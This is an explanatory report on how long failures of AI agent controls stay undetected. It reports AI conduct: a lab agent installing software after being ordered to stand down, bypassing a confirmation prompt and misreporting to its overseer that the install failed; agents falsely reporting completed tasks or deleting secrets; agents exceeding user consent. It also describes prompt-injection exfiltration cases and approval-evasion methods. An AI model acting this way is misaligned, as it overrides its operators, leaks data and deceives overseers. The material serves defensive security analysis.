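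Real consent can also be too vague to cover a particular action. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

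The problem grows when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the first agent hands it over. Microsoft added a category for agents that claim permissions they don't have, and recommends that agents prove their identity cryptographically instead of stating their role.

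For human users, NVIDIA recommends that software admit only named people and give the agent no more permissions than its user has. With those limits, an employee of the accounting firm who couldn't open a client's file himself couldn't get it by asking the assistant, whatever reason he gave.

### "A person who approves an action has understood it"

Microsoft's red team exploited failures in human approval more consistently than any other kind. It wore reviewers down with repeated requests, split harmful actions into steps that each looked harmless, and got agents to skip approval in systems where a model decided when to ask for it. In several assessments, an outside input led to stolen data or access to further systems without any human approval after the agent had started.

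Attackers could often prepare by asking the agent how it worked. Agents revealed the names of their tools and the conditions under which they asked for approval, and many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on such details. Microsoft made this disclosure one of its seven new categories. It can be more harmful than a chatbot revealing its instructions, which may only embarrass the operator, because it can show an attacker which actions nobody will review.

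Anthropic tested how well people review commands by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

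The testers had less reason to be careful than the accounting firm's employees would have, because they weren't working on their own projects and knew they were in a study. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic published this result, like the approval rate, to support moving away from manual review. The artificial conditions are less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were the same at both stages, though the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest.

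People seem to pay more attention when they get fewer, more meaningful questions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may be bad rather than dangerous, but the users evidently read them. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and approval screens that software generates directly from the action. If the assistant writes the description, instructions injected through an email can influence what the employee reads before approving the action.

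Even a careful reviewer can approve one action and have the agent carry out a different one. In an early version of Jing's system, approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run. The agent could obtain approval, replace the file, and run the replacement. Two of seven tests of this kind actually deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to the file's exact contents and had the software check them again just before running it, after which none of the seven tests ran anything.

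A second defect let the agent use an approval more than once. The system blocked only 77.8% of reuse attempts, and making every approval valid for a single use raised the rate to 100%. For the accounting firm, the equivalent would be a mail server that sends an email only once, and only if the message and attachment are identical to those the employee approved.

### "The test itself still works"

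Jing's benchmark also found an undefined variable that made the gate crash on two kinds of request. The system treated each crash as a refusal, so the fault made it appear stricter. Neither this defect nor the reusable approvals were visible in the overall results. The log was complete when actions came one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of the records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. A lock that made programs take turns eliminated the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

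The benchmark found all four defects, and design review found none. Jing argues that security tests must execute real actions, because the two approval defects became clear only when one test destroyed a decoy file and another reused an old approval. The results are good evidence for such tests, but they are weak evidence against design review because Jing worked alone on both the system and the benchmark, and an independent reviewer might have noticed more. Ordinary code-checking tools can also often find an undefined variable without running the code.

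One of Jing's own tests also proved faulty. In a group of 32 test cases, Jing deliberately broke part of the system, for example by making the log unwritable, and checked that the system then refused to act. After a software change, one of these faults silently stopped taking effect because the system now wrote by a different path. The measured share of safe refusals fell from 87.5% to 81.2% (a difference of two cases, if the rate covers all 32), although the system had not become less safe. When Jing extended the fault to the new path, the result returned to 87.5%.

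Here the broken test made the system look worse, which gave Jing a reason to investigate. A broken attack test more often makes a system look better. Some of Jing's attacks never reached the agent, a script never ran, and the scoring program mistook ordinary words in a reply for a refusal. Each mistake produced a plausible result at first. If the accounting firm's spam filter deleted all 300 of its hostile test emails, the firm would record 300 clean trials without having tested the assistant.

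The usual safeguard is to run the same attacks with the control switched off. Jing compared the results of 88 attacks with and without the sandbox. The sandbox stopped 45 attacks that succeeded without it, and no attack succeeded only when the sandbox was on. The other 43 had the same outcome either way, so they provide no evidence that the sandbox works. Counting every failed attack as a success for the sandbox would have overstated its effect.

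Such a run can do real damage. In Jing's first attempt without the sandbox, two attacks reached the live system from the test copy and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the change, and Jing restored the file and excluded the attacks that could reach the live system. For this kind of test, the accounting firm would be wise to use invented clients and a mail server with no outside connection.

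## Records from deployed agents: how long failures went unnoticed

A red-team test shows that a control fails on the day of the test, but not how long it had been failing. Few organisations publish the dates needed to measure that period. The best public records concern weaknesses that security researchers found in widely used agents. A few case studies and incident reports also describe failures that involved no attacker.

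### Five weaknesses in widely used agents

In each of these cases, hostile text from outside could make an agent pass private data to an attacker.

| Weakness and product | Product launched | Reported | Fixed | Finder | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link flaw, Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023 | February 2024 | July 2024 | Johann Rehberger | None known |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023 | January 2025 | May 2025 | Aim Security | None, according to Microsoft |
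| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | February 2025 | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | Radware | None known |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | Noma | None known |
| ReLeak (three flaws), Microsoft Copilot | Unknown for the affected features | Unknown | 2026 | Cato AI Labs | None found by Cato |

The link flaw is the oldest. *Trust No AI*, a 2024 survey of prompt injection, describes how a hostile email could make Copilot collect data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link, which sent the data out only if the user clicked it.

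Attackers could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot, without the user clicking anything. They only had to send an email, which Copilot would read along with the user's other mail. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports the account of Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, whose team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Information Security Buzz dates the repair to May, while Gruss put the total time at five months.

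The GCVE (2025) database entry for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) shows that its number was reserved on 9 April 2025 and that Microsoft published the entry on 11 June, but it gives no start date for the vulnerability. It also has a dash where the affected version would normally be. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers have no version number to compare with the entry and can't use it to work out when they became vulnerable.

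The dates are more exact for ForcedLeak, a weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for sales and customer-service agents. Attackers could submit hostile text through a form open to any visitor to a company's website. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* reports that Salesforce learned of the weakness on 28 July 2025, acknowledged it three days later, and deployed a fix on 8 September. The public learned of it on 25 September. The fix is an enforced control that, according to Salesforce's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, prevents agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

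ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent for long research tasks, when a user had connected it to Gmail. The dates come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which adds that OpenAI acknowledged the fix in September, about a month after making it. The 2026 case, ReLeak, is a group of three flaws that, like ShadowLeak, needed no click from the user. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft has patched all three.

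### How long the weaknesses could have existed

Four of the cases have enough dates to calculate both intervals. Where only the month is known, the result is a range or an approximation.

| Weakness | Launch to report | Report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Link flaw | About 3 months | 4 to 6 months |
| EchoLeak | About 14 months | 3 to 5 months |
| ShadowLeak | About 4 months | 1 to 2 months |
| ForcedLeak | About 9 months | 42 days |

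The time from launch to report is only an upper limit on how long a weakness existed before it was reported, because the weakness may have appeared well after launch. In the case of ForcedLeak, ThaiCERT reports that Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses included expired domains. An attacker can't take over a domain while its owner keeps renewing it. If the registration lapsed some months after Agentforce's launch, attackers couldn't have used this route to extract data until then, and nine months is too long an estimate.

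The four months for ShadowLeak are also an overestimate, because the attack needed the connection to Gmail, which OpenAI added after it launched Deep Research. The 14 months for EchoLeak include the July 2024 repair of the link flaw and an unknown number of model updates. The weakness could have been there from the first day, or one of those changes could have created it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses EchoLeak to illustrate what investigators still don't know. They can't tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the hidden commands or recognised them and complied anyway. Without the change logs for Copilot's defences and for the patch, they also can't judge whether the repair was adequate. Those logs might also show when the weakness first appeared.

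The time from report to fix is more certain, because people recorded both events. For EchoLeak, it was between 90 days (31 January to 1 May) and 150 days (1 January to 31 May). During that time, Microsoft and Aim knew that a single email could extract a company's data, but the companies at risk did not. Gruss called the delay very long for a repair of this kind. He said it was partly because the weakness was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it.

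If the accounting firm had used Copilot, it would have been exposed to the weakness for up to 14 months before anyone knew about it, and more frequent testing might have shortened that period. It would then have remained exposed for another three to five months after Microsoft found out, a period that only a faster repair could have shortened.

### Whether a test could have found them earlier

These discoveries were late only if testing could have revealed the failures sooner, and the evidence for that varies from case to case.

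The evidence is mixed on whether earlier testing would have caught EchoLeak. Microsoft had known since February 2024 that a hostile email could make Copilot collect private data, so its testers had 11 months to look for a version that needed no click. But Aim's specialists needed about three months to find one, and Gruss said Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points along the way. A routine test before launch would therefore probably have missed EchoLeak.

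The case for calling ForcedLeak a late discovery is stronger. When EchoLeak became public on 11 June 2025, Gruss named Salesforce's Agentforce as a product that might have the same kind of weakness. Aim had delayed publication until Microsoft fixed the flaw, and hoped the news would alert other vendors. Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce 47 days after the EchoLeak disclosure, and Salesforce fixed it 42 days after that. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim's research group, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak. Aim benefits from presenting its discovery as the first of a family, and the two attacks entered by different routes. But by mid-June, Salesforce's testers had access to a published description of EchoLeak and a public suggestion that a similar attack might work on Agentforce.

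ReLeak raises the same question about Microsoft's own repair. According to TechRadar, Microsoft responded to EchoLeak by restricting the outside addresses from which a user's browser could load images. Cato found that other Microsoft services, including Teams, could still contact outside addresses on Copilot's behalf, so stolen data could leave without passing through the browser. If these other routes were already open in May 2025, they stayed open for at least seven months after the EchoLeak repair. A tester could have looked for them by repeating the original attack and changing only the route the data took out, much as in the variants of the accounting firm's September test.

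### What "no known exploitation" rests on

None of the five weaknesses has a publicly known victim. For EchoLeak, Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, only three days after the weakness became public. Microsoft runs the servers, so it is in a much better position to know, but it also has an interest in the answer.

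Customers could hardly check for these failures themselves. Gruss said Copilot concealed where its instructions had come from, so a user couldn't trace what had happened. ShadowLeak sent the stolen data out from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the theft might therefore leave no trace in the victim's browser or in the software a company uses to monitor its computers.

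An accounting firm that lost a client file this way could search its records carefully and find nothing. The lack of reported victims makes a large, careless campaign unlikely, since some of the data would probably have turned up. It is much weaker evidence against a few targeted thefts.

### Delays when an agent acts without an attacker

The same delays occur when an agent goes beyond its task without anyone misleading it. These incidents show how slowly an operator can learn what its own agent has done, though they provide no evidence about prompt injection.

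On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, between 44 and 74 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Even if OpenAI found out on 1 August, it took longer to notice the access than to report it.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April. The earliest breach therefore became public 91 to 120 days after it happened. Anthropic needed time to investigate before publishing, so 120 days is an upper limit on how long the company took to notice.

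The security company Manifold has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Hal Lonas, Trulioo's technology chief, told IT Brew that this was far too long, though he accepted that a company may need time to fix a weakness before describing it.

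The true median is probably longer than 70 days, because the figures cover only incidents that were in the collection on 30 October. A September incident could be included only if the company disclosed it within 59 days, so incidents from that month that took longer to disclose are missing. August is affected too, but less.

Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% identified the exact model and version. If the accounting firm read about an agent that deleted a customer's records, it would usually lack the details needed to test whether its own assistant could do the same. Manifold sells security for AI systems and benefits if disclosure looks poor, but anyone can check both figures against the published reports.

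### An unauthorised installation at a university laboratory

Cuadros and Maiga (2026) traced one failure almost minute by minute in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, using command logs, messages and a later examination of the files. It happened at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that ran six agents. The main agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run any command that didn't require administrator rights. An oversight agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its work. The main agent had written guidelines to ask first about anything uncertain and also to be resourceful before asking, but no rule about installing software.

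The head of the lab asked both agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately, the oversight agent objected, and the head decided to wait. The oversight agent then ordered the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the order.

Six hours later, the head forwarded a social-media thread about the same tool for discussion. The thread was written for human developers and contained no attack. When he asked for the day's insights, the main agent described the tool as the solution to some technical problems. He replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered that it would proceed "with your approval" and started the installation in the same turn.

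The first command stopped at a confirmation prompt, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips the prompt. This installed 107 add-ons and overwrote the register of the lab's 17 original ones. The agent then installed a package that affected the whole computer and tried to install another that required administrator rights, which the operating system blocked. Twelve minutes after forwarding the thread, the head noticed what was happening and told the agent to stop, which it did.

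Although a person had caught the agent in the act, it took three days to find all the damage. After 18 hours, the oversight agent found and removed the package that affected the whole computer. It missed the 107 add-ons and the overwritten register, which were found only on the third day, through a systematic examination of the files. The delay was partly because the oversight agent ran only when the head opened a session with it.

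The main agent told the oversight agent that the installation had failed because a component was missing, and suggested finding a better way to install such components. It didn't mention that the installation was unauthorised or that most of it had succeeded, so a reviewer who relied on this message would not have known to look for the 107 unwanted components.

The refusal did not last because it was a behavioural control, a message that competed with a general instruction to solve problems. The lack of administrator rights, which was an enforced control, stayed in effect. Cuadros and Maiga recommend turning every important refusal into a rule that software enforces, and comparing the complete state of the files before and after an incident.

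The case gives little support for their broader hypothesis, which they call "ambient persuasion", that ordinary persuasive text can push agents into unauthorised actions. They offer it only as a hypothesis. The agent was already inclined to install the tool before it saw the thread, and it had wide permissions and contradictory guidelines. The logs show no comparable incident in the previous two weeks, but that is a short period. Cuadros also built the system and took part in the incident, although the logs support the reported sequence of events.

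The entry point contained no hostile text, so a test suite made up entirely of attacks would not include this case. The accounting firm could add a test in which a partner tells the assistant not to use a certain file-sharing service, and a colleague later forwards a favourable review of it. The assistant would fail the test if it uploaded a file there.

### An audit after six weeks of daily use

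Unlike the Cincinnati incident, many failures have no witness and are found only when someone looks for them. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Aliabadi (2026) studied this problem in his own records, a collection of text files and small programs for his job search, language study and personal administration. Three agent tools edited the files every day under one set of rules. He logged every failure that seemed likely to happen again. Almost all of the 118 he logged were from the six weeks between 4 September and 15 October 2026.

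The largest group, 48 of the 118 failures, consisted of outdated statements in the documentation, such as a wrong count or a program's old name. Agents treat the documentation as instructions, so an outdated statement can lead to a wrong action. On 14 October, Aliabadi had a language model audit the whole collection twice. The audits found 38 outdated statements, which he recorded as 35 failures. Without those 35, outdated documentation would account for 13 of 83 failures.

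He found more failures on 14 October because he looked harder, not because the agents had suddenly become worse. A chart of failures found per week would rise sharply in the last week, although the errors had built up earlier. Since he created the collection on 28 July, none could have been more than 78 days old. An operator whose first thorough test finds dozens of problems should likewise not conclude that they are new, or that the quiet months before were safe.

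Aliabadi then measured how much such an audit misses. He took a copy of the files from just before the corrections, when they contained 47 known outdated statements, and added 20 errors of his own. Three Claude models each audited the copy three times.

| Model | Real outdated statements found per run | Planted errors found per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
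| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

Repeating the audit helped less than expected because the runs tended to miss the same statements. If the three Sonnet runs had been independent, together they should have found about 87% of the real statements, but they found 64%. All nine runs missed the same 12 statements, about a quarter of the total, whereas nine independent runs would have missed about 1%. Reruns of a fixed attack suite have the same limitation. These results probably overstate the audit's performance a little, because an earlier audit by a language model had originally identified 22 of the 47 statements.

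The gap between the two columns suggests that planted weaknesses can make a test look better than it is. Most of Aliabadi's planted errors contradicted another file or a directory listing, which made them easy to check. Real errors were often subtler. If the accounting firm measured its red team only on weaknesses it had planted itself, it could overestimate the team's chance of finding a real one, and so underestimate how long real ones would last.

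His repairs tended to be narrow. When he added a check for one form of outdated statement, a different form appeared within one to nine days. In the whole log, failures of the same kind recurred after 39 repairs and did not recur after eight. For the other 71, he couldn't tell, usually because less than a week had passed. One repair created a new failure. An agent removed a personal identifier from a file, then wrote the identifier into the log entry about the removal, where the program that searched for secrets didn't look.

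Aliabadi also replayed five old failures with and without their fixes, three times each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks. Three of the failures never occurred, even without the fix. He suggests that some rules guard against mistakes that newer models no longer make. But three runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%, which is too little evidence to justify removing a safeguard. The original failures also came from other models, and in one scenario the written rule stayed in place throughout.

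The log covers one person's files, and he wrote the rules, made most of the repairs and settled the disputed classifications. He left out small mistakes that he corrected in conversation. Most of the failures had nothing to do with security, so the log can't show how common prompt injection is. The log is valuable for its audit experiment, which compared the number of errors found with the number known to exist, a comparison that none of the records from commercial products allows.

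### Two weeks of deliberate probing

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate attempt to cause failures, whereas Aliabadi mostly waited for them to appear. The team ran six agents around the clock on separate virtual machines, with email accounts, long-term memory and access to a chat server. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents and found at least ten significant security breaches.

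In one experiment, a researcher who had no authority over an agent invented an urgent problem and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent supplied 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the text of nine messages. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number, so a tester who tried nothing else would have recorded a pass. But when asked for the complete email containing the number, the agent sent all of it, including bank details.

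Some failures would have been hard for an owner to notice. A researcher told an agent a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its own mail program, losing access to its email, and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. An operator who monitored agents by reading their reports would record all of these as successes.

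The study suggests that deliberate probing can reveal in two weeks failures that might otherwise stay hidden for months. It can't show how much time probing saves, because it had no comparable group of unprobed agents. The agents were also experimental, with few restrictions, and some of their scheduled tasks didn't work properly. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur, and they didn't count attempts. They did publish some failed attacks. For example, the agents refused to help forge an email and resisted one attempt at social engineering.

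### Failures that never reach the record

A weakness enters the public record only after someone finds it and decides to publish it. This distorts the intervals in opposite directions.

The published record leaves out weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and these may last the longest. Suppose ten weaknesses go live on the same day. Researchers find five of them, after 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 months, and the other five are still unknown after two years. The average in the published record would be nine months. The true average would be at least 16.5 months, and that minimum would keep rising until someone found the rest.

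Weaknesses that developers find themselves are also mostly missing. OpenAI's announcement about its Atlas browser is an exception. If Microsoft's testers find a flaw in Copilot and fix it on the company's servers the next day, customers don't have to do anything and may never hear of it. Outside researchers found all five weaknesses in the first table, but this doesn't mean that outsiders find most weaknesses, since they have more reason than developers to publish what they find. Counting quick internal repairs would lower the average, but nobody outside the companies knows how many there are.

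The choice of targets adds to the problem, because most of the people who find these flaws sell security products, and a flaw in a famous agent attracts more attention than one in an obscure agent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. One found an ordinary software error in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which didn't check whether a click had come from the user. A cluster like this may reflect what researchers were working on that spring more than any change in the agents.

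The case studies have a different bias, because the researchers chose to record failures in systems they had built. Operators who keep detailed logs will notice more failures than those who don't, and researchers have a reason to write about unusual incidents. The agents in these studies also had wider permissions than most companies would allow. The studies are good evidence of how a failure can stay hidden, but they can't show how long failures usually stay hidden elsewhere.

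The famous cases may understate how long a flaw in the accounting firm's agent would go unnoticed. Copilot and Agentforce have many customers, and security companies compete to find flaws in them. No outside researcher has a reason to examine the firm's particular combination of system prompt, tools and client folders, so only the firm's own test or an attacker would find a weakness in it.

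## The cost of finding failures late

The accounting firm found its assistant's weakness after 196 days and fixed it two weeks later. If the firm had tested the assistant before launch, it might have made the same repair, such as one new rule on the mail server. But the delay meant that a client file could have left the firm in June, somebody had to check seven months of email for signs of theft, and staff may have come to rely on the assistant doing things it should never have done.

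### Four costs of delay

| Cost | What the firm pays for | Does it grow with delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm during the exposure window | Client files that reach attackers | Yes, while hostile text keeps arriving |
| Repair | Changing the assistant or the software around it | Not necessarily |
| Investigation | Finding out whether anyone used the weakness | Yes, as far back as the firm's records go |
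| Rework | Changing routines that depend on the faulty behaviour | Yes, if people keep building such routines |

An investigation takes longer when there is more material to check. Suppose the assistant reads 2,000 outside items a day, a program flags one in 1,000 as suspicious, and an employee needs ten minutes to check each flagged item. The employee would need under five hours to check the 28 items flagged over 14 days, and 60 hours to check the 360 flagged over 180 days.

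False alarms take up much of this time. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched a month of GitHub discussions for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed text from AI review tools and project owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Many of these came from people discussing or reporting prompt injection.

If the accounting firm keeps its mail logs for only 90 days, the cost of checking them stops growing after 90 days. But this doesn't save the firm money, because it can no longer find out what happened before the oldest remaining log and might have to warn every client whose files the assistant could open.

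Rework is easy to overlook. A partner at the firm may have told clients to email the assistant whenever they need a copy of their tax return. The safest repair, removing the assistant's access to client folders, would then deprive those clients of a service that nobody would have missed in March.

Something similar is happening on GitHub, where text in a hidden comment doesn't appear on the page but usually reaches an AI agent. Nakibly and Babo found attacks in such comments, but mostly they found projects using them to pass notes between their own agents, a use that grew fivefold in four months. Anyone who can post a comment can forge a note, and 47 of the notes recorded approvals or skipped checks.

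Nakibly and Babo tried 43 real attacks on five models, and removing the hidden comments stopped all of them. This repair is easy for a project whose agents have never used hidden notes, but a project that depends on them would first have to move its notes elsewhere, which takes more work the more agents use them.

### Where the "100 times" figure comes from

Software engineers have long held that mistakes cost far more to repair when they are found late. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the claim to Barry Boehm, who first reported it in 1976. His 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, used data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. In large projects, the cost of a repair rose about a hundredfold between the first stage of work and delivery. Boehm also found that the cost rose less steeply in small projects, but people quote that result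 less often.

The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work. One wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, and to tests and manuals that also need changing. This is plausible, but there is less published evidence than the number of citations suggests. Menzies and colleagues found that nearly every later source led back to Boehm's book or his related papers. They found only nine sources with data from real projects, and the original data for many of these are no longer available.

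Another popular version, from a textbook by Roger Pressman, puts the cost of correcting an error at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, a set of notes on GitHub about this claim, reports that Pressman cites 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", and that there is little evidence such an institute existed. The software newsletter Computer Things says the study doesn't exist, relying on a long search by Laurent Bossavit. IBM may well have taught such a course, but course notes aren't a study. Companies that sell testing tools still repeat the figures, as Synopsys does in *Cost to fix bugs during each SDLC phase*.

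Averaging the published ratios doesn't give a reliable figure. Berry reproduces a table from a 2010 NASA report with nine estimates of how many times more a requirements error costs when found in testing than when found at the start. Their average is 177. Menzies and colleagues checked the nine estimates and found that only Boehm's was based on data from real projects. Four were made-up examples. The largest of the nine, 1,000, has no cited source, and without it the average falls to 74.

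Berry also lists newer studies that did find an increase. In a 2016 study, a requirements error cost 6.7 times as much to repair in testing, and in a 2017 study the average ratio reached 24. So repair costs rise in some projects, but nobody has established a multiplier that the accounting firm could apply to its assistant.

### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, which included banking systems, web shops and medical devices. Developers had logged when they introduced each error, when they removed it, and how long they spent on it. The table gives median times per error.

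| Error introduced during | Removed at the first review | Removed during system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

The only statistically significant increase across the stages compared was for errors made in planning, which took 8 minutes to resolve in an early review and 24 minutes during the first tests of the code.

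These results are good evidence against a universal hundredfold rule, but they can't exclude a smaller increase. Times varied so much between errors that even a rise from 13 to 33 minutes, for requirements errors found when developers combined their code, was not statistically significant. The projects also followed a method designed to catch errors early, and had removed 44% of them before coding began. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that promotes this method.

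For a company with an agent already in use, the main problem is that the data stop before release. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier studies found steep increases well before release, so some increase should have been visible. That is a fair objection to Boehm's curve, but it doesn't show what happens to repair costs once customers use the software, when a repair may also involve distributing an update and answering complaints. At an industry workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM said that repairs after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones in large projects, though they did not publish the underlying data. For some minor errors at NASA's Johnson Space Center, the average repair took 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

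How much later work depends on a part of an agent helps predict how expensive that part will become to repair. Few things depend on the absence of a mail-server rule, so adding one should cost about the same in September as in March. Changing what the assistant can read is more like correcting a requirements error, because employees and other software may have adapted to its current access.

All these studies measure developers' work and leave out what an attacker did before the repair. Dozens of client files can leave a firm before someone writes the rule that stops the leak, even if the rule takes only two hours to write, so a quick repair is no evidence that finding the failure late did little harm.

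### Software vulnerabilities and the timing of attacks

Ordinary software has much longer records of exposure than AI agents. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by NIST researchers, cites a study in which attacks on flaws unknown to the public lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Other flaws last much longer. Where the age of the faulty code is known, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in July to October 2026 as in 2025.

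Repairs take months too. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The initiative gives vendors 120 days, so these times may reflect the deadline as much as the difficulty of the repairs. In 2026, Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days.

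Attackers can be much faster once a flaw is public. CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Among those listed within 90 days of their public record, the median delay from record to listing was two to five days in every year since 2022, and about a quarter were listed by the day the record appeared. These figures leave out every flaw with no known attack in its first 90 days, so they don't show that attackers use a typical flaw within a week.

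The risk therefore varies from day to day during an exposure window. By one estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, other people independently rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws in a year. A weakness that nobody knows about may do no harm for months and then suddenly become dangerous. This could happen to the accounting firm even if nobody had examined its assistant, because attackers could learn what to try from a published attack on a similar product, as with EchoLeak, and delay would then do the most harm after publication.

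The 5.7% estimate may also be out of date. In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI agents can now find and confirm flaws in real software without human help. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed rose from 39,638 in January to October 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, though few records show how much of this came from AI. If more people can search cheaply, someone is more likely to find an unknown weakness.

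### How often agents encounter hostile text

The harm from a long exposure window also depends on how much hostile text the agent reads. Researchers have measured this in three places, none of them email, using considerably different definitions.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 and found injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or one in 124,000. In a larger set of 15,387 instances, only 13 tried to obtain private data or a system prompt. The largest group told AI systems to produce rubbish, and thousands of others tried to protect a site's content or detect bots. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of instances, so a test before launch could have covered most of them. But the search looked for known phrases, so its results make hostile text look more uniform than it is.

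Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for hidden text instead of particular phrases. They examined 142.7 million items and found text directed at AI agents in about one in 63,000. Attacks on other people's agents were far rarer, at one in 3.3 million. These attacks were quite well prepared. More than half targeted the agents that a project used to sort reports, review code or run tests, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read how the project worked.

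Injected text is much more common when the sender stands to gain directly. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the hiring company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence software in about 1%. In over 90% of these cases, the hidden text only listed extra skills or experience, so explicit instructions to the model appeared in fewer than about one résumé in 1,000. The data come from one company, and applicants elsewhere may behave differently.

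The closest evidence for email comes from Sublime Security, which sells email protection. Its *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* reports that attacks on agents that manage a mailbox are still mostly demonstrations. The injections the company sees most often are meant to make a filter classify a malicious message as harmless, but it gives no rate.

All these counts are probably too low, because they miss techniques the researchers did not search for and can miss hostile text that websites show only to AI agents. Google reported in April 2026 that malicious injections in an archive of the public web had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It described most of them as experiments or pranks, and left out most social media.

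### An illustrative estimate of exposure

Suppose again that the firm's assistant reads 2,000 outside items a day. If one in 100,000 is hostile, and hostile items succeed 5% of the time, the expected number of compromises per day is 2,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05, or 0.001. That adds up to 0.18 over 180 days and 0.014 over 14 days. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is about 16% over 180 days and 1.4% over 14 days.

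These inputs are invented, so it is worth seeing how much the answer changes with the share of hostile items.

| Hostile items | Comparable measurement | Expected compromises in 180 days | Expected compromises in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3.3 million | Attacks on GitHub | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| 1 in 100,000 | All injected text on the web | 0.18 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Explicit instructions in résumés, at most | 18 | 1.4 |

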